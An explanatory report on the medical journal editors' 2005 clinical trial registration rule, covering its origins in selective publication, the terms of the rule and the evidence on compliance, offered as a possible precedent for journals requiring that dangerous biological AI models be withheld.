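# The medical journals' 2005 trial registration rule as a model for withholding dangerous AI models

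## Why medical editors wanted trials registered

In September 2004 the editors of eleven medical journals announced, through the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), that they would consider a clinical trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. The rule took effect in 2005. The editors used their control over publication to change what researchers do years before they write a paper, so the rule is a possible precedent for keeping dangerous AI models from spreading. They wanted to fix a flaw in medical evidence that researchers had been measuring for decades.

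### How missing trials mislead doctors

A clinical trial is an experiment on people. Investigators divide volunteers into groups, usually at random, give one group the treatment being tested and another a placebo or the standard treatment, and compare the results. A sponsor, often the drug's manufacturer, pays for the trial. Any single trial can give a misleading result by chance, so doctors and the experts who write treatment guidelines look at all the trials of a treatment together. That works only if they can find them all. Selective publication is the practice of deciding whether to publish a trial based on its result.

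Suppose a company runs ten trials of a new antidepressant, all the same size. Each trial measures how many more points patients on the drug improve on a depression scale than patients on placebo. The ten results are 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1, which average 1 point. Now suppose only the best four appear in journals. A doctor who reads all four carefully will find an average benefit of 3 points, three times the true figure, and every trial will favor the drug. Nobody has falsified a number. The doctor can't correct for the error, because the four papers don't mention the other six trials. Any side effects that showed up only in those six are missing too.

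Antidepressant trials are a well-measured real example of selective publication. A company that wants US approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency has a nearly complete list. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the journals, adding newer drugs to an earlier study of 74 trials of 12 older ones. FDA reviewers had judged 38 of the 74 older trials positive, and journals published all but one of these, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a review of the same data. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a favourable reading that the FDA had not shared, and 3 were published in line with the FDA's view, according to *Recognising, investigating and dealing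 with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010). As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94 percent, appeared favourable, while the FDA had judged only 51 percent of all 74 trials positive.

The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. Turner's team used a standard measure of effect, the gap between the drug and placebo averages divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The journal figure was about a third too high, a much smaller exaggeration than in the invented example, and the drugs still beat placebo on the full data. But an error of that size matters when a doctor is weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

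The evidence suggests that studies go unpublished mostly because of decisions by researchers and their sponsors, although editors like exciting results too. Dickersin and Min (1993), in *Publication bias: the problem that won't go away*, pooled four investigations that had followed 997 studies from the start. Studies with statistically significant results had nearly three times the odds of publication. For controlled trials the ratio was about six, though this estimate is imprecise because there were only 280 of them. In every case of non-publication, the investigators had made the decision, not an editor. Dickersin and Chalmers report that researchers who don't publish a trial usually say the results did not interest them. Companies have a further motive to withhold results, and research they fund is less likely to be published than research funded by others.

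Most of the missing trials are never submitted to a journal, so editors have no chance to publish them. Some of these unreported trials might have prevented deaths. *Registering clinical trials* (Tonks, 1999) describes a trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, that went unreported for over a decade although its data suggested that the drug raised the death rate among heart attack patients. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing drugs of the same class, which by an estimate Tonks cites shortened the lives of up to 70,000 people a year in the United States. That estimate covers the whole class, and nobody can know how many of those patients would have been saved if the lorcainide trial had been published.

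### The idea of a registry, and why it stalled

A registry is a public, searchable database in which investigators record that a trial exists and what it will measure, with a date, before anyone knows the result. In the ten-trial example, a doctor would find ten entries in the registry and four papers in the journals, and would know to ask about the other six. Because the entry lists the planned outcomes, a reader can also catch outcome switching, in which investigators measure a dozen things and write up whichever came out well. When researchers in Denmark compared published trials with the plans that an ethics committee had approved, they found that nearly two thirds of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one planned outcome, according to Dickersin and Chalmers. A registry of this kind does not hold results, so the doctor would still have to find the results of the six unpublished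 trials elsewhere.

Thomas Chalmers, an American physician, suggested a registry covering all of medicine in a letter to a journal in 1977. A more influential argument came from the oncologist John Simes. *Publication bias: the case for an international registry of clinical trials* (Simes, 1986) compared two treatments for ovarian cancer twice, first using published trials and then using trials that investigators had registered before their results were known. The published trials showed a statistically significant difference in survival, but the registered trials did not. A statistician who later worked for Simes pointed out on StatsChat (2013) that the regimen that looked better was also more toxic, so patients relying on the published evidence would have accepted harsher side effects for a survival gain that was small and quite possibly zero. Simes concluded that medicine needed an international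 registry of all trials.

Researchers agreed at meetings through the 1990s, starting in Brussels in 1991, that investigators should register every trial, but little happened for a long time. In 1997, *An amnesty for unpublished trials* (Roberts and Hoey, 1997), written on behalf of nearly 100 medical journals, invited anyone who knew of an unreported controlled trial to send in a short form, even if they didn't have the data. The editors would put the list on the web so that people reviewing the evidence on a treatment could contact the investigators. They were sympathetic to investigators who had changed jobs or run out of money for writing up, and they accepted part of the blame because journals have limited space. But an amnesty usually works because people who don't come forward face a penalty, and this one had no penalty. Dickersin and Chalmers list amnesties among several remedies of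 the period, none of which proved satisfactory.

Two years later Richard Horton of The Lancet and Richard Smith of the BMJ declared the case for registering trials "unanswerable". Their journals hosted a conference on the subject in London with the British drug industry's association. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) recounts that Horton and Smith accepted that editors had a part to play. One of them had begun a scheme for registering trial plans, but neither made registration a condition of publication. Companies objected to registration, telling its advocates that they needed to protect information about products in development, patents and the identity of good recruiting centres, and that they did not want members of the public contacting them.

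Several registries existed by then. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to carry out a 1997 law. One of its purposes, according to Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration: The Differing Views of Industry, the WHO, and the Ottawa Group*, was to help patients with serious and life-threatening diseases find trials they might join. A publisher and a group of researchers had created a separate international register at about the same time, and there were others, each with its own scope and its own list of things to record. The BMJ said these early efforts failed because the registries were too diverse and too easy to ignore. Eighteen years after Simes's paper, investigators could still ignore them all without penalty. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004) described registration as largely voluntary and said that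 registries contained only a small proportion of trials.

### The paroxetine scandal

In 2004 there was public anger over one drug, the antidepressant paroxetine. Sold as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain, it was the biggest earner of its maker, GlaxoSmithKline. Between 1994 and 1998 the company tested it on adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. Barbara Sibbald reported in the Canadian Medical Association Journal that a confidential company memo from 1998, leaked to the press in 2004, treated the trial as showing no benefit and recommended that the company "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit the commercial damage. A 2001 paper on the trial in a psychiatric journal nonetheless concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

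On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued the company for fraud. According to CNN/Money's *Spitzer sues Glaxo over Paxil* (2004), he alleged that it had run at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents but published only one, and that the others had failed to show a benefit and had pointed to a higher risk of suicide. The FDA had approved the drug only for adults, but doctors could still prescribe it to younger patients, and by Spitzer's count they wrote nearly 900,000 prescriptions for them in 2002. Psychiatric News' *Drug Maker Charged With Fraud Over Paxil Marketing* (2004) reports that the company had told its sales staff that the drug had "REMARKABLE efficacy and safety" in adolescents.

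GlaxoSmithKline denied the charges. It said it had given every paediatric study to the regulators and had publicly communicated data from all of them, and that the memo did not express its position. In late August it settled, paying the state $2.5 million and agreeing to put summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on its website, the Associated Press reported in *GlaxoSmithKline settles lawsuit, agrees to release negative data on antidepressant Paxil* (2004). Two weeks later the ICMJE announced its rule. Dickersin and Chalmers say the scandal prompted it. They are probably right that it took a scandal to make editors act, because the arguments for registration had barely changed since 1986.

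The later history of Study 329 shows how little happens once a bad paper is in print, so any real power editors have over investigators comes before publication. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wider set of civil and criminal charges, among them that the Study 329 article was misleading and that the company had helped prepare and distribute it. Independent researchers reanalysed the trial in 2015 and found the drug ineffective and unsafe for adolescents. The journal attached no warning until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern, a notice that a paper is in doubt. A lawyer had sued to force a retraction three weeks earlier, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 with the journal's review still unfinished, according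 to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

### Why publication is a lever

Journals have that power because researchers and sponsors both want something only a journal can give. University researchers need papers in respected journals to get jobs, promotions and grants. A sponsor wants doctors to prescribe its drug, and a favourable trial in a journal that doctors read and trust helps more than an advertisement could. Companies can legally sell a drug without publishing its trials. The FDA approves drugs on the data companies submit, and some of the trials behind approved antidepressants have never appeared in print. But a company that stays out of the leading journals loses attention and credibility with doctors.

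The ICMJE's editors believed that the chance to publish a positive study in a prominent journal would be "a juicy enough carrot" to make companies register, according to California Healthline's *Twelve Medical Journal Editors Announce Plans To Publish Only Registered Trials* (2004), which took the phrase from the Washington Post. When a trial begins, the sponsor does not know whether it will want to advertise the result, so to keep open the option of publishing its successes it has to register every trial, including those that will fail. In the ten-trial example, editors could never have seen the six missing papers, but they get all ten trials onto the public record by threatening to refuse the four that the company cares about. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, expected pressure from researchers too, since they could decline to work on trials they knew the top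 journals would never take.

Some people doubted from the first day that the rule would work. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought a national registry made sense but said "it is hard for a group of private journals to change the industry". Refusing to publish unregistered trials puts no pressure on people who don't mean to publish, or on investigators outside universities who gain little from a paper. It also puts less pressure on authors if they can take an unregistered trial to another good journal that doesn't require registration.

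### The question for AI models

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as the sequences of proteins or genomes, and predicts or designs molecules, genes or whole genomes. The same ability that helps a laboratory design a medicine might help someone design a more dangerous virus. The model's weights are a large file of numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing safeguards. Developers who worry about misuse can withhold the model, which means not releasing its weights, code or training data to the public, whether or not they publish a paper about it. Or they can offer managed access, giving the model only to users they have checked, on terms that depend on the risk. Many of the people who build these models are academics who, like trial investigators, want papers in leading journals. Could journals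 make withholding or managed access a condition of publication, as they did with trial registration? The registration rule requires disclosure, which journals exist to provide and most scientists already say they believe in, whereas a rule on dangerous models would require editors to turn authors away for sharing too much.

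## The registration rule of 2004 and 2005 and its first effects

All eleven member journals jointly published the editorial that announced the registration rule, and it went online on 8 September 2004. The members were the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA, The Lancet, Annals of Internal Medicine and one general medical journal each from Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Croatia. A journal that refused unregistered trials on its own would have lost good papers to its rivals. By acting together, the best-known journals removed that risk among themselves. They could not bind other journals, and the editors wrote "We speak only for ourselves" while encouraging others to follow. *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research* (Eysenbach, 2004) committed the Journal of Medical Internet Research to the same policy before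 the end of September.

### The terms of the rule

The rule covered any trial that assigned people in advance to a treatment or comparison group to find out whether a medical intervention affected their health. It applied to surgery, devices and behavioural treatments as well as drugs, and to companies and universities in every country. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors exempted studies done for other purposes, such as learning how the body absorbs and clears a drug or whether the drug is seriously toxic.

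Investigators had to register a trial by the time its first patient enrolled, before anyone could know the result. Compliance is easy to check because the registry records the date of each entry. An editor who knows when enrolment began only has to compare two dates and doesn't need to judge the science.

Trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 had to be registered at or before the start of enrolment. For trials already under way, the editors set a separate deadline of 13 September 2005, about a year after the announcement. Because trials often run for years, a rule without this second date would either have barred all ongoing trials from publication or left them unregistered. But investigators could register an ongoing trial when they already had some idea of its results, so these late entries give weaker protection against outcome switching than entries made at the start.

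The only penalty was that member journals would not consider a paper on a trial that had not been registered in time. The editors could not fine or inspect anyone. Under the rule as written, the penalty was permanent, because an investigator who had enrolled even one patient without registering could not go back and register in time. The penalty was also awkward for editors to use, because rejecting a sound but unregistered trial would add to the number of unpublished trials, which they were trying to reduce.

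### Which registries counted

The editors set conditions for registries but did not endorse a particular one. A registry had to be free for the public to search electronically, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and managed by a not-for-profit organisation. It also needed some way of checking that entries were valid.

These conditions ruled out a company's own website, because one company would control it and no other company could use it. GlaxoSmithKline had just agreed to keep this kind of online register of its trials for ten years, as part of its settlement with New York (Kondro, 2004, *New standard of disclosure set*). The ICMJE also told the University of Pennsylvania that the registration site it had started in August 2005 did not meet the criteria, according to *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, an article based on interviews with registry staff and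 universities.

In September 2004 the editors knew of only one registry that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov. Eysenbach complained that it was open only to US federal agencies and to sponsors that had applied to the FDA for permission to test a product. Fernández-González writes that a few weeks after the announcement, the editors acknowledged in a second statement that the site accepted only US-sponsored trials. For a short time, then, they were asking many foreign investigators to use a registry that did not accept their trials. ClinicalTrials.gov began including international trials that autumn, according to The Scientist's *A Question of Quality*.

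The main alternative was the ISRCTN register in Britain, which charged investigators about $150 a trial and belonged to a for-profit company. The company handed its registration work to a not-for-profit body to comply with international guidelines (Faure and Hrynaszkiewicz, 2011, *The ISRCTN Register*). By 2007, five registries met the editors' terms.

### Clarifications in 2005, expansion in 2007

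As the first deadline approached, sponsors and investigators wanted to know exactly what they had to do. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) answered them in May in a second joint editorial, *Is This Clinical Trial Fully Registered?*

Much of the uncertainty was about early research. Phase 1 drug trials look for major toxicity and measure how the body handles the drug, while phase 3 trials test whether a treatment works well enough to change medical practice. The editors confirmed that they required registration for phase 3 but not for phase 1. Other studies fall between the two, exploring the biology of a disease or helping a sponsor decide whether a bigger trial is worth running. The editors worried that requiring public registration of these studies might slow innovation, so for the next two years each editor would decide case by case. Authors who had not registered such a study would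 have to convince the editor that they had a sound reason.

The editors adopted a list of 20 items for each entry, drawn up by an advisory group at the World Health Organization (WHO). The list covers the trial's identifying number and registration date, its funders and sponsors, people to contact, the condition and treatment under study, who may take part, how many participants the investigators want and when they expect to start. It also includes the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial is meant to measure, and when it will be measured. The editors' example, "blood pressure at 12 months", is specific enough to expose outcome switching.

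The editors said they would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. They were concerned that some drug companies were writing "investigational drug" where the drug's name should go, which meant that people searching for trials of a particular drug would not find the entry. Deborah Zarin, the director of ClinicalTrials.gov, had found such entries in a search of the registry on 4 May 2005. US law required companies to fill in that field for trials of serious diseases, but it did not specify how informative the entry had to be. The editors still allowed companies some secrecy, and would accept a company's serial number in place of a name for a drug not yet on sale. Later in May, Jeffrey Drazen of the New England Journal of Medicine told the press that GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Pfizer were "making a mockery" of the effort, according to California Healthline's *Three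 Pharmaceutical Companies Fail To Provide Data on Clinical Trials*.

Companies had a commercial argument for being vague. According to Fernández-González, GlaxoSmithKline told the WHO in January 2006 that early disclosure would let competitors copy innovative ideas. The WHO's list of October 2005 had marked five items, including the treatment and the outcomes, that sponsors might be allowed to disclose late, according to a comparison in the National Academies' *Current Registry Activities*. *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* (2006), in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, reports that in May 2006 the WHO decided against allowing any delay.

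The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reviewed the rule in June 2007, as it had promised, and widened it. It accepted registration in any of the "primary registers" that the WHO was beginning to recognise around the world, which are run by not-for-profit bodies, take any interventional trial and pass their data to the WHO. It also extended the rule to phase 1 trials, previously exempt, if they began enrolling on or after 1 July 2008, because early studies can reveal safety problems and guide later research. The editors did not require anyone to post results, but they removed one reason for not posting them by promising that a summary of under 500 words in the trial's registry would not count as prior publication and so would not rule out a later paper.

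### The summer of 2005

The best early evidence on the rule's effects comes from the registry itself. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) compared the whole database on 20 May, before either deadline, with the whole database on 11 October, four weeks after the second deadline. They also analyzed the trials added between those dates separately.

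| ClinicalTrials.gov | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials of interventions | 11,025 | 19,355 |
| of these, from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| from universities, foundations and similar bodies | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations registering trials | 667 | 1,969 |

The registry took five years to reach 13,153 records, then grew by 73 percent in less than five months. Most of the increase came in the weeks around 13 September. Universities and similar bodies, which had barely used the registry before, supplied more than half of the new interventional trials. Companies more than doubled their total, and by October the 20 largest drug companies by US sales were all registering trials.

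The entries also became more informative, though unevenly. Zarin and her colleagues searched the drug and vaccine trials for entries that gave a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of a name or serial number. The share of company records with such a phrase fell from 10 percent in May to 2 percent in October. Four companies were responsible for all of them. Merck was the worst in May, with vague entries for 120 of its 132 trials, or 91 percent. By October it had corrected 119 of those and had one vague entry in 184 trials. GlaxoSmithKline named the drug in nearly all its new entries but left most of its old ones unchanged, so 21 percent of its records were still uninformative. Pfizer's figure was 11 percent. The search caught only obvious phrases, so an entry reading "antibiotic" would have passed.

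Companies did worse on the primary outcome field, leaving it blank in 24 percent of the 2,670 interventional trials they added over the summer. Novartis accounted for more than a third of the blanks, having filled in the field for only 8 of its 239 trials. Pfizer, one of the companies Drazen had criticised, filled it in for 221 of 224. Completed entries were often vague. When the researchers graded 657 entries from the ten largest companies, only 31 percent included both a specific measure and a time. Others read "clinical response" or "tolerability", which would leave the investigators free to choose almost any measurement later.

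Drazen and Alastair Wood called the rule "a resounding success" in an editorial published alongside the study, while grading some companies "improved but could do better". Open Access News' *More on OA to clinical drug trial data* (2006) reprinted much of the editorial. Drazen and Wood used the variation between companies to answer the argument about trade secrets. They argued that if Merck and Novartis had to leave the outcome blank to stay competitive, it was hard to see how so many of their competitors could fill it in. This is a good reply to the claim that disclosure is commercially impossible, though it doesn't show that disclosure does companies no commercial harm.

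### Did the rule cause the increase?

Drazen and Wood had no doubt that the rule caused the rise in registrations. They pointed out that the rate of registration fell after the deadline, though it stayed higher than before the announcement. A general change in attitudes towards openness would not explain a peak in mid-September. But the editors were judging their own policy, and they had no comparison group of investigators exempt from the rule. Several other pressures were also pushing companies towards registration in the same months.

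The most important rival explanation for the increase in registrations was the industry's own promise. In January 2005 four trade associations representing drug makers in Europe, Japan, the United States and worldwide pledged that their members would register all trials except exploratory ones. EFPIA, IFPMA, JPMA and PhRMA's *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (2005) set the same two dates as the editors had, 1 July and 13 September, and named ClinicalTrials.gov as a suitable place to register. A company that registered its trials that summer might therefore have been keeping its association's promise. But the associations had evidently taken their dates from the editors, and the National Academies' account describes the pledge as partly a response to the ICMJE's requirements. The pledge was therefore at least as much one of the ways the rule worked as a rival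 explanation for the increase.

The pledge was also weaker than the rule. It let companies register trials up to 21 days after enrolment began, and its minimum list of information included the type of treatment but not the drug's name or the trial's outcomes. The associations offered only to explore putting further details in a secure, non-public repository, which journals could see when a company wanted to publish. ClinicalTrials.gov did not require companies to fill in the outcome field either, and before May 2005 they had commonly left it blank. But they completed it for 76 percent of the trials they added that summer. Neither the registry's requirements nor the industry's pledge can explain this change, but the editors had explicitly asked for outcomes.

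Lawsuits and scandals mattered too. Besides the paroxetine case, there was public alarm about the safety of Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Members of Congress had introduced bills to make registration compulsory, with fines, and legislators in 20 US states had introduced 55 bills. A company might well have registered its trials to look better in court or to head off a new law. But GlaxoSmithKline's settlement required it to post trials on its own website, not on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the existing 1997 law covered only some trials. Of the industry trials added over the summer, 45 percent did not fall under the FDA applications that could trigger that law, compared with 4 percent of those on file in May.

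The WHO did most of its part later. In November 2004, a ministerial meeting in Mexico City called for a network linking the world's registries. By its own account, the WHO set up its platform in August 2005, and it launched the platform in May 2006, after the spike. Joining was voluntary. Fernández-González notes that WHO experts, as well as Dickersin and Chalmers, largely credit the editors' announcement for the Mexico declaration.

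The universities are the strongest evidence that the rule increased registration. The industry pledge did not cover them and Spitzer was not suing them, but their researchers needed to publish. Their registered interventional trials rose from 273 to 4,825, a far steeper increase than the companies'. Many of the new entries also came from places where US politics had little influence. Of the trials these bodies registered over the summer, 52 percent took place outside the United States, compared with 21 percent before. The British register similarly added 845 trials from outside the United Kingdom in 2005, up from 142 in 2004, while its British entries fell, according to Faure and Hrynaszkiewicz.

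In the interview for *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin said the public saw why registries mattered only after the outcry over Vioxx and Paxil, but that the surge in registrations began only with the editors' announcement. She was probably right to credit both. The scandals explain why editors, companies and politicians all acted when they did, but thousands of academics registered their trials by the deadline because they risked losing a publication if they didn't.

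The spike in registrations at the deadline was an ambiguous success. Much of it was a backlog. Of the 1,493 trials added to the British register in 2005, investigators registered 1,246 after the trial had begun. Zarin's team also could not say what share of all trials had been registered, because nobody knew how many trials there were.

Later figures suggest that the change lasted. Zarin said in 2006 that the site was still receiving four times as many registrations a week as before the rule, and by April 2007 it held more than 40,000 trials. *Trends in global clinical trial registration* (Viergever and Li, 2015) counted interventional trials across 16 registries that supply data to the WHO's platform. Registrations rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 15,752 in 2005 and 23,384 in 2013. Because the number of trials might have grown anyway, the paper also compared registrations with the number of papers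 about clinical trials published in the same year. There were 12 registrations for every 100 papers in 2004 and 53 in 2005, and the average for 2005 to 2013 was 61. This measure is rough, since one trial can produce several papers or none, but a boom in research is unlikely to explain the jump. The catch-up in 2005 inflates that year's figure but cannot explain why registrations were higher still in 2013, although by then laws and other measures were adding to the editors' pressure.

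### Why compliance was cheap

The editors could rely on an existing registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which had been running for five years by the time of the deadline. It was free to use, with a web form for entering trials and staff who checked entries for missing fields and contradictions. Zarin put its budget at $3 million a year, which comes to roughly $100 for each trial on file in May 2006, and said it kept costs down by sharing systems with the National Library of Medicine's other databases. She also said the library could handle the rush because it had a year's notice of the deadline.

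An investigator therefore had to spend some time filling in a form or risk being unable to publish in a leading journal. The information already existed, because nobody can run a trial without deciding what treatment to test, on whom, and what to measure. Companies had more to lose, since registering showed their plans to competitors, and this may be one reason some of them left the most revealing fields blank. The rule gave investigators a reason to register that they had mostly lacked before, and university researchers with nothing to hide had little reason to refuse.

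The editors' announcement had less effect where registering was less convenient. Registrations in North America and Europe jumped in 2005, but Viergever and Li found only modest rises that year in India and Japan. Registrations in both countries rose sharply after local measures, including national registries, and investigators registered most of the two countries' trials in those registries. Japan's increase came without a comprehensive law on registration. Viergever and Li consider registries in the local language particularly important because researchers can use them more easily and because the people who run them press ethics committees, funders and governments to require registration.

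## How far journals applied the rule

The eleven journals that announced the rule publish only a small share of the world's clinical trials. An investigator who enrolled patients before registering a trial could still send the paper to thousands of other journals. How well the threat of rejection worked therefore depended on whether those journals also adopted the rule and rejected papers on trials that broke it.

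### Journals outside the committee

Seven years after the deadline, most medical journals still did not require registration. Wager and Williams (2013), in *“Hardly worth the effort”?*, randomly selected 200 of the 3,512 journals listed in a large database of controlled trials and searched their websites in June 2012 for any mention of registration. Of the 200, 55 (28 percent) required it, three encouraged it, and 142 stated no requirement. Wager and Williams replaced journals that had no website or no instructions in English, so the share of all journals requiring registration may have been even lower.

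Some journals seem to have misunderstood registration. One assured authors that it would publish "preregistered" data, as if registration might count against a paper. Another 13 had no registration rule but told authors to follow the 2008 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of ethics for research on people. That version requires investigators to register every trial before recruiting anyone, but authors would have had to look it up to learn this.

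Wager and Williams also interviewed 16 editors and publishers from 15 journals, 11 of which required registration. Several feared losing papers to rivals. One editor saw no reason to bar interesting papers "until the rival journals make it mandatory", although that editor's own journal already claimed to require registration. Another said that a journal would handicap itself by setting stricter terms than bigger journals did. Each journal outside the group faced this problem alone, while the member journals had largely avoided it by acting together.

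Wager and Williams put this worry to other editors, who replied that requiring registration had not reduced their submissions. This is encouraging but weak evidence. It comes from a handful of people, and most of the journals in the interviews did little to check registration, so researchers with unregistered trials had no strong reason to avoid them.

Editors gave other reasons too. Some at middle-ranking journals that rarely received the main report of a trial thought the rule was for the journals that did. One thought it "hardly worth the effort" to register a trainee doctor's small comparison of two licensed drugs. Another, whose journal took a third of its content from emerging markets, did not know what registration systems existed there, although investigators in those countries could use ClinicalTrials.gov.

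Journals usually checked by asking authors for a registration number when they submitted the paper. "You ask the authors and trust them" was a typical comment. One argument for trust was that authors had no reason to lie, since other researchers could easily expose them. A minority, mainly at bigger journals and publishers, insisted on rigorous checks. One publisher was auditing all its journals. Some said their own editors were the ones who needed policing.

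Journals that had publicly endorsed the ICMJE's recommendations were not much stricter. *Endorsement of ICMJE’s Clinical Trial Registration Policy* (Hooft, Korevaar and colleagues, 2014) examined the instructions that 747 journals gave authors in 2011. All the journals published randomised trials and had endorsed the ICMJE's recommendations, a reporting checklist for trials called CONSORT, or both. Of these journals, 51 percent told authors that they had to register their trials. The figure was 37 percent among journals that had endorsed only the ICMJE's recommendations, compared with 67 percent among those that had endorsed only CONSORT.

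Hooft and colleagues then surveyed the editorial offices, and 253 of 692 replied. Two thirds of those who answered the question said they would consider a trial registered after its first participant had enrolled. Even among journals that said they required registration, 56 percent would consider one. Many of these journals had adopted a weaker rule than the committee's, requiring only that authors register before publication. An investigator can satisfy that rule after seeing the results, which defeats much of the purpose of registration. Some offices also seemed unsure of their own policy, since a quarter of those that said they required registration did not state this in their instructions. Compliance across all 692 journals may have been worse, because journals that ignored the rule had less reason to answer a survey about it.

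The journals that authors most wanted to publish in were stricter. In the same survey, 76 percent of journals in the top quarter by impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) required registration, compared with less than 50 percent in each of the lower three quarters. An author who broke the rule was therefore likely to be shut out of the more prestigious journals but could probably still publish elsewhere.

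Requirements have probably become more common since. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical trial registration and CONSORT adherence in obstetrics and gynecology journals*, found that 36 of 51 English-language journals in that specialty (71 percent) required registration, but only one of eight Chinese-language journals did. These were established specialist journals, so the 71 percent is not directly comparable with the 28 percent from Wager and Williams's random sample. Among the English-language journals, 88 percent of trials were registered where the journal's own instructions required it, against 68 percent where the instructions didn't mention it. The difference between journals on the ICMJE's list of followers and the rest was smaller, at 90 percent against 82. A journal's own instructions may therefore matter more than the recommendations it endorses, although better-run trials may simply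 go to journals with clearer rules.

Some journals outside the committee did work to enforce the rule. In early 2022, the Journal of Advanced Nursing created a post for an editor to handle all new papers that tested interventions (Noyes, 2023). Two other nursing journals from the same publisher copied it and gave their editors extra training. Noyes, who held the original post, says it worked well at finding problems. But many smaller journals publish only a few trials a year and could not easily justify a specialist.

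### How many trials met the deadline

The steep rise in registrations after 2005 overstates compliance, because many investigators registered late. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) pooled 40 studies of whether published trials had been registered, covering 8,773 trials in total, and estimated that investigators had registered 53 percent of them at some point. Only 24 of the studies, covering 5,529 trials, recorded the timing. Based on those, the paper estimated that investigators had registered just 20 percent of trials prospectively, meaning on or before the day the first participant enrolled.

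Trinquart and colleagues estimated that prospective registration rose from 3 percent of trials published in 2009 to 21 percent of those published in 2013. The estimate is rough because it rests on seven studies, each covering a single year and often a single specialty, and rates in the wider set of studies ranged from 4 to 90 percent. Some of the earlier trials had also started before the rule existed, since a trial typically takes about five years from first enrolment to publication.

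More recent figures are much higher. *Prospective Registration of Trials* (Mongin, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,093 rheumatology trials that began after 2005 and were published between 2009 and 2022. Investigators had registered 58.6 percent of them prospectively, and the share rose by about three percentage points a year to 73 percent in 2022. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* (Klatte, Sluka and colleagues, 2023) followed 473 trials that a Swiss ethics committee approved between 2016 and 2020. Investigators had registered 69 percent of them before enrolling anyone.

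These percentages do not all measure the same thing, because researchers define "prospective" differently. The ICMJE allows no delay after the first enrolment, but US law gives investigators of many trials 21 days. Some researchers allow 30 days so that they don't count investigators who obeyed the law as late, and at least one team has allowed 60. Allowing a month raises the Swiss rate from 69 to 78 percent.

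An editor checking whether a trial was registered before it started may also have to work out which dates to compare. Some registries record when an investigator submitted an entry, some when staff approved it, and some both. ClinicalTrials.gov has often shown only the month in which a trial started, so researchers have had to choose a day. An investigator can also change the start date later, making a late registration look as if it was on time.

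| Trials | Source | Delay allowed | Registered in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 published in BioMed Central's BMC series, 2013 | Harriman and Patel | none | 31% |
| 486 published in ten leading US specialty journals, 2010–2015 | Gopal and colleagues | 30 days | 70% |
| 1,093 published in rheumatology, 2009–2022 | Mongin and colleagues | under 30 days | 59% |
| 473 approved by a Swiss ethics committee, 2016–2020 | Klatte and colleagues | none | 69% |
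| The same 473 | Klatte and colleagues | 30 days | 78% |

Many investigators registered too late for the choice of definition to explain most of the problem. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, studied journals published by their own employer, BioMed Central. Half of the investigators who registered late, but before submitting their papers, did so more than 356 days after the first participant enrolled. The longest delay was over four and a half years. Investigators registered six more trials only after submitting the paper, perhaps because an editor asked for a registration number.

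Delays on this scale undermine the reason for registering. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) examined 486 trials in journals of US specialist societies, all of which endorsed registration. Investigators never registered 47 of the trials and registered another 99 more than 30 days late. By the time they registered 67 of those 99, the first patients could already have reached the point at which the main outcome was measured. The investigators could therefore have looked at early results before declaring what they were testing, although nobody knows how many did. Unregistered trials were more likely to report a favourable result, at 89 percent against 64 percent of registered ones. Selective publication could explain that gap, but so could other differences between registered and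 unregistered trials.

Journals that endorse the ICMJE's recommendations publish a larger share of properly registered trials. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* examined 149 published trials on COVID-19 and found that investigators had prospectively registered 69 percent of those in journals that followed the ICMJE, compared with 26 percent of those in other journals. But in rheumatology, 16 percent of the trials that ICMJE-endorsing journals published in 2022 missed the registration deadline. Leading general medical journals also made exceptions. Seidler (2019) cites a finding that investigators had retrospectively registered 28 percent of the trials in the six highest-ranked of these journals.

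Nearly all trial papers in the member journals now include a registration number. *Reporting of Trial Registration Numbers in Publications of Vaccine Randomized Clinical Trials* examined 2,174 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found a number in 98 percent of those in member journals, 92 percent of those in journals that said they followed the recommendations, and 85 percent of those elsewhere. The number shows only that an entry exists, so a reader still has to look up the entry to find out when the investigators made it.

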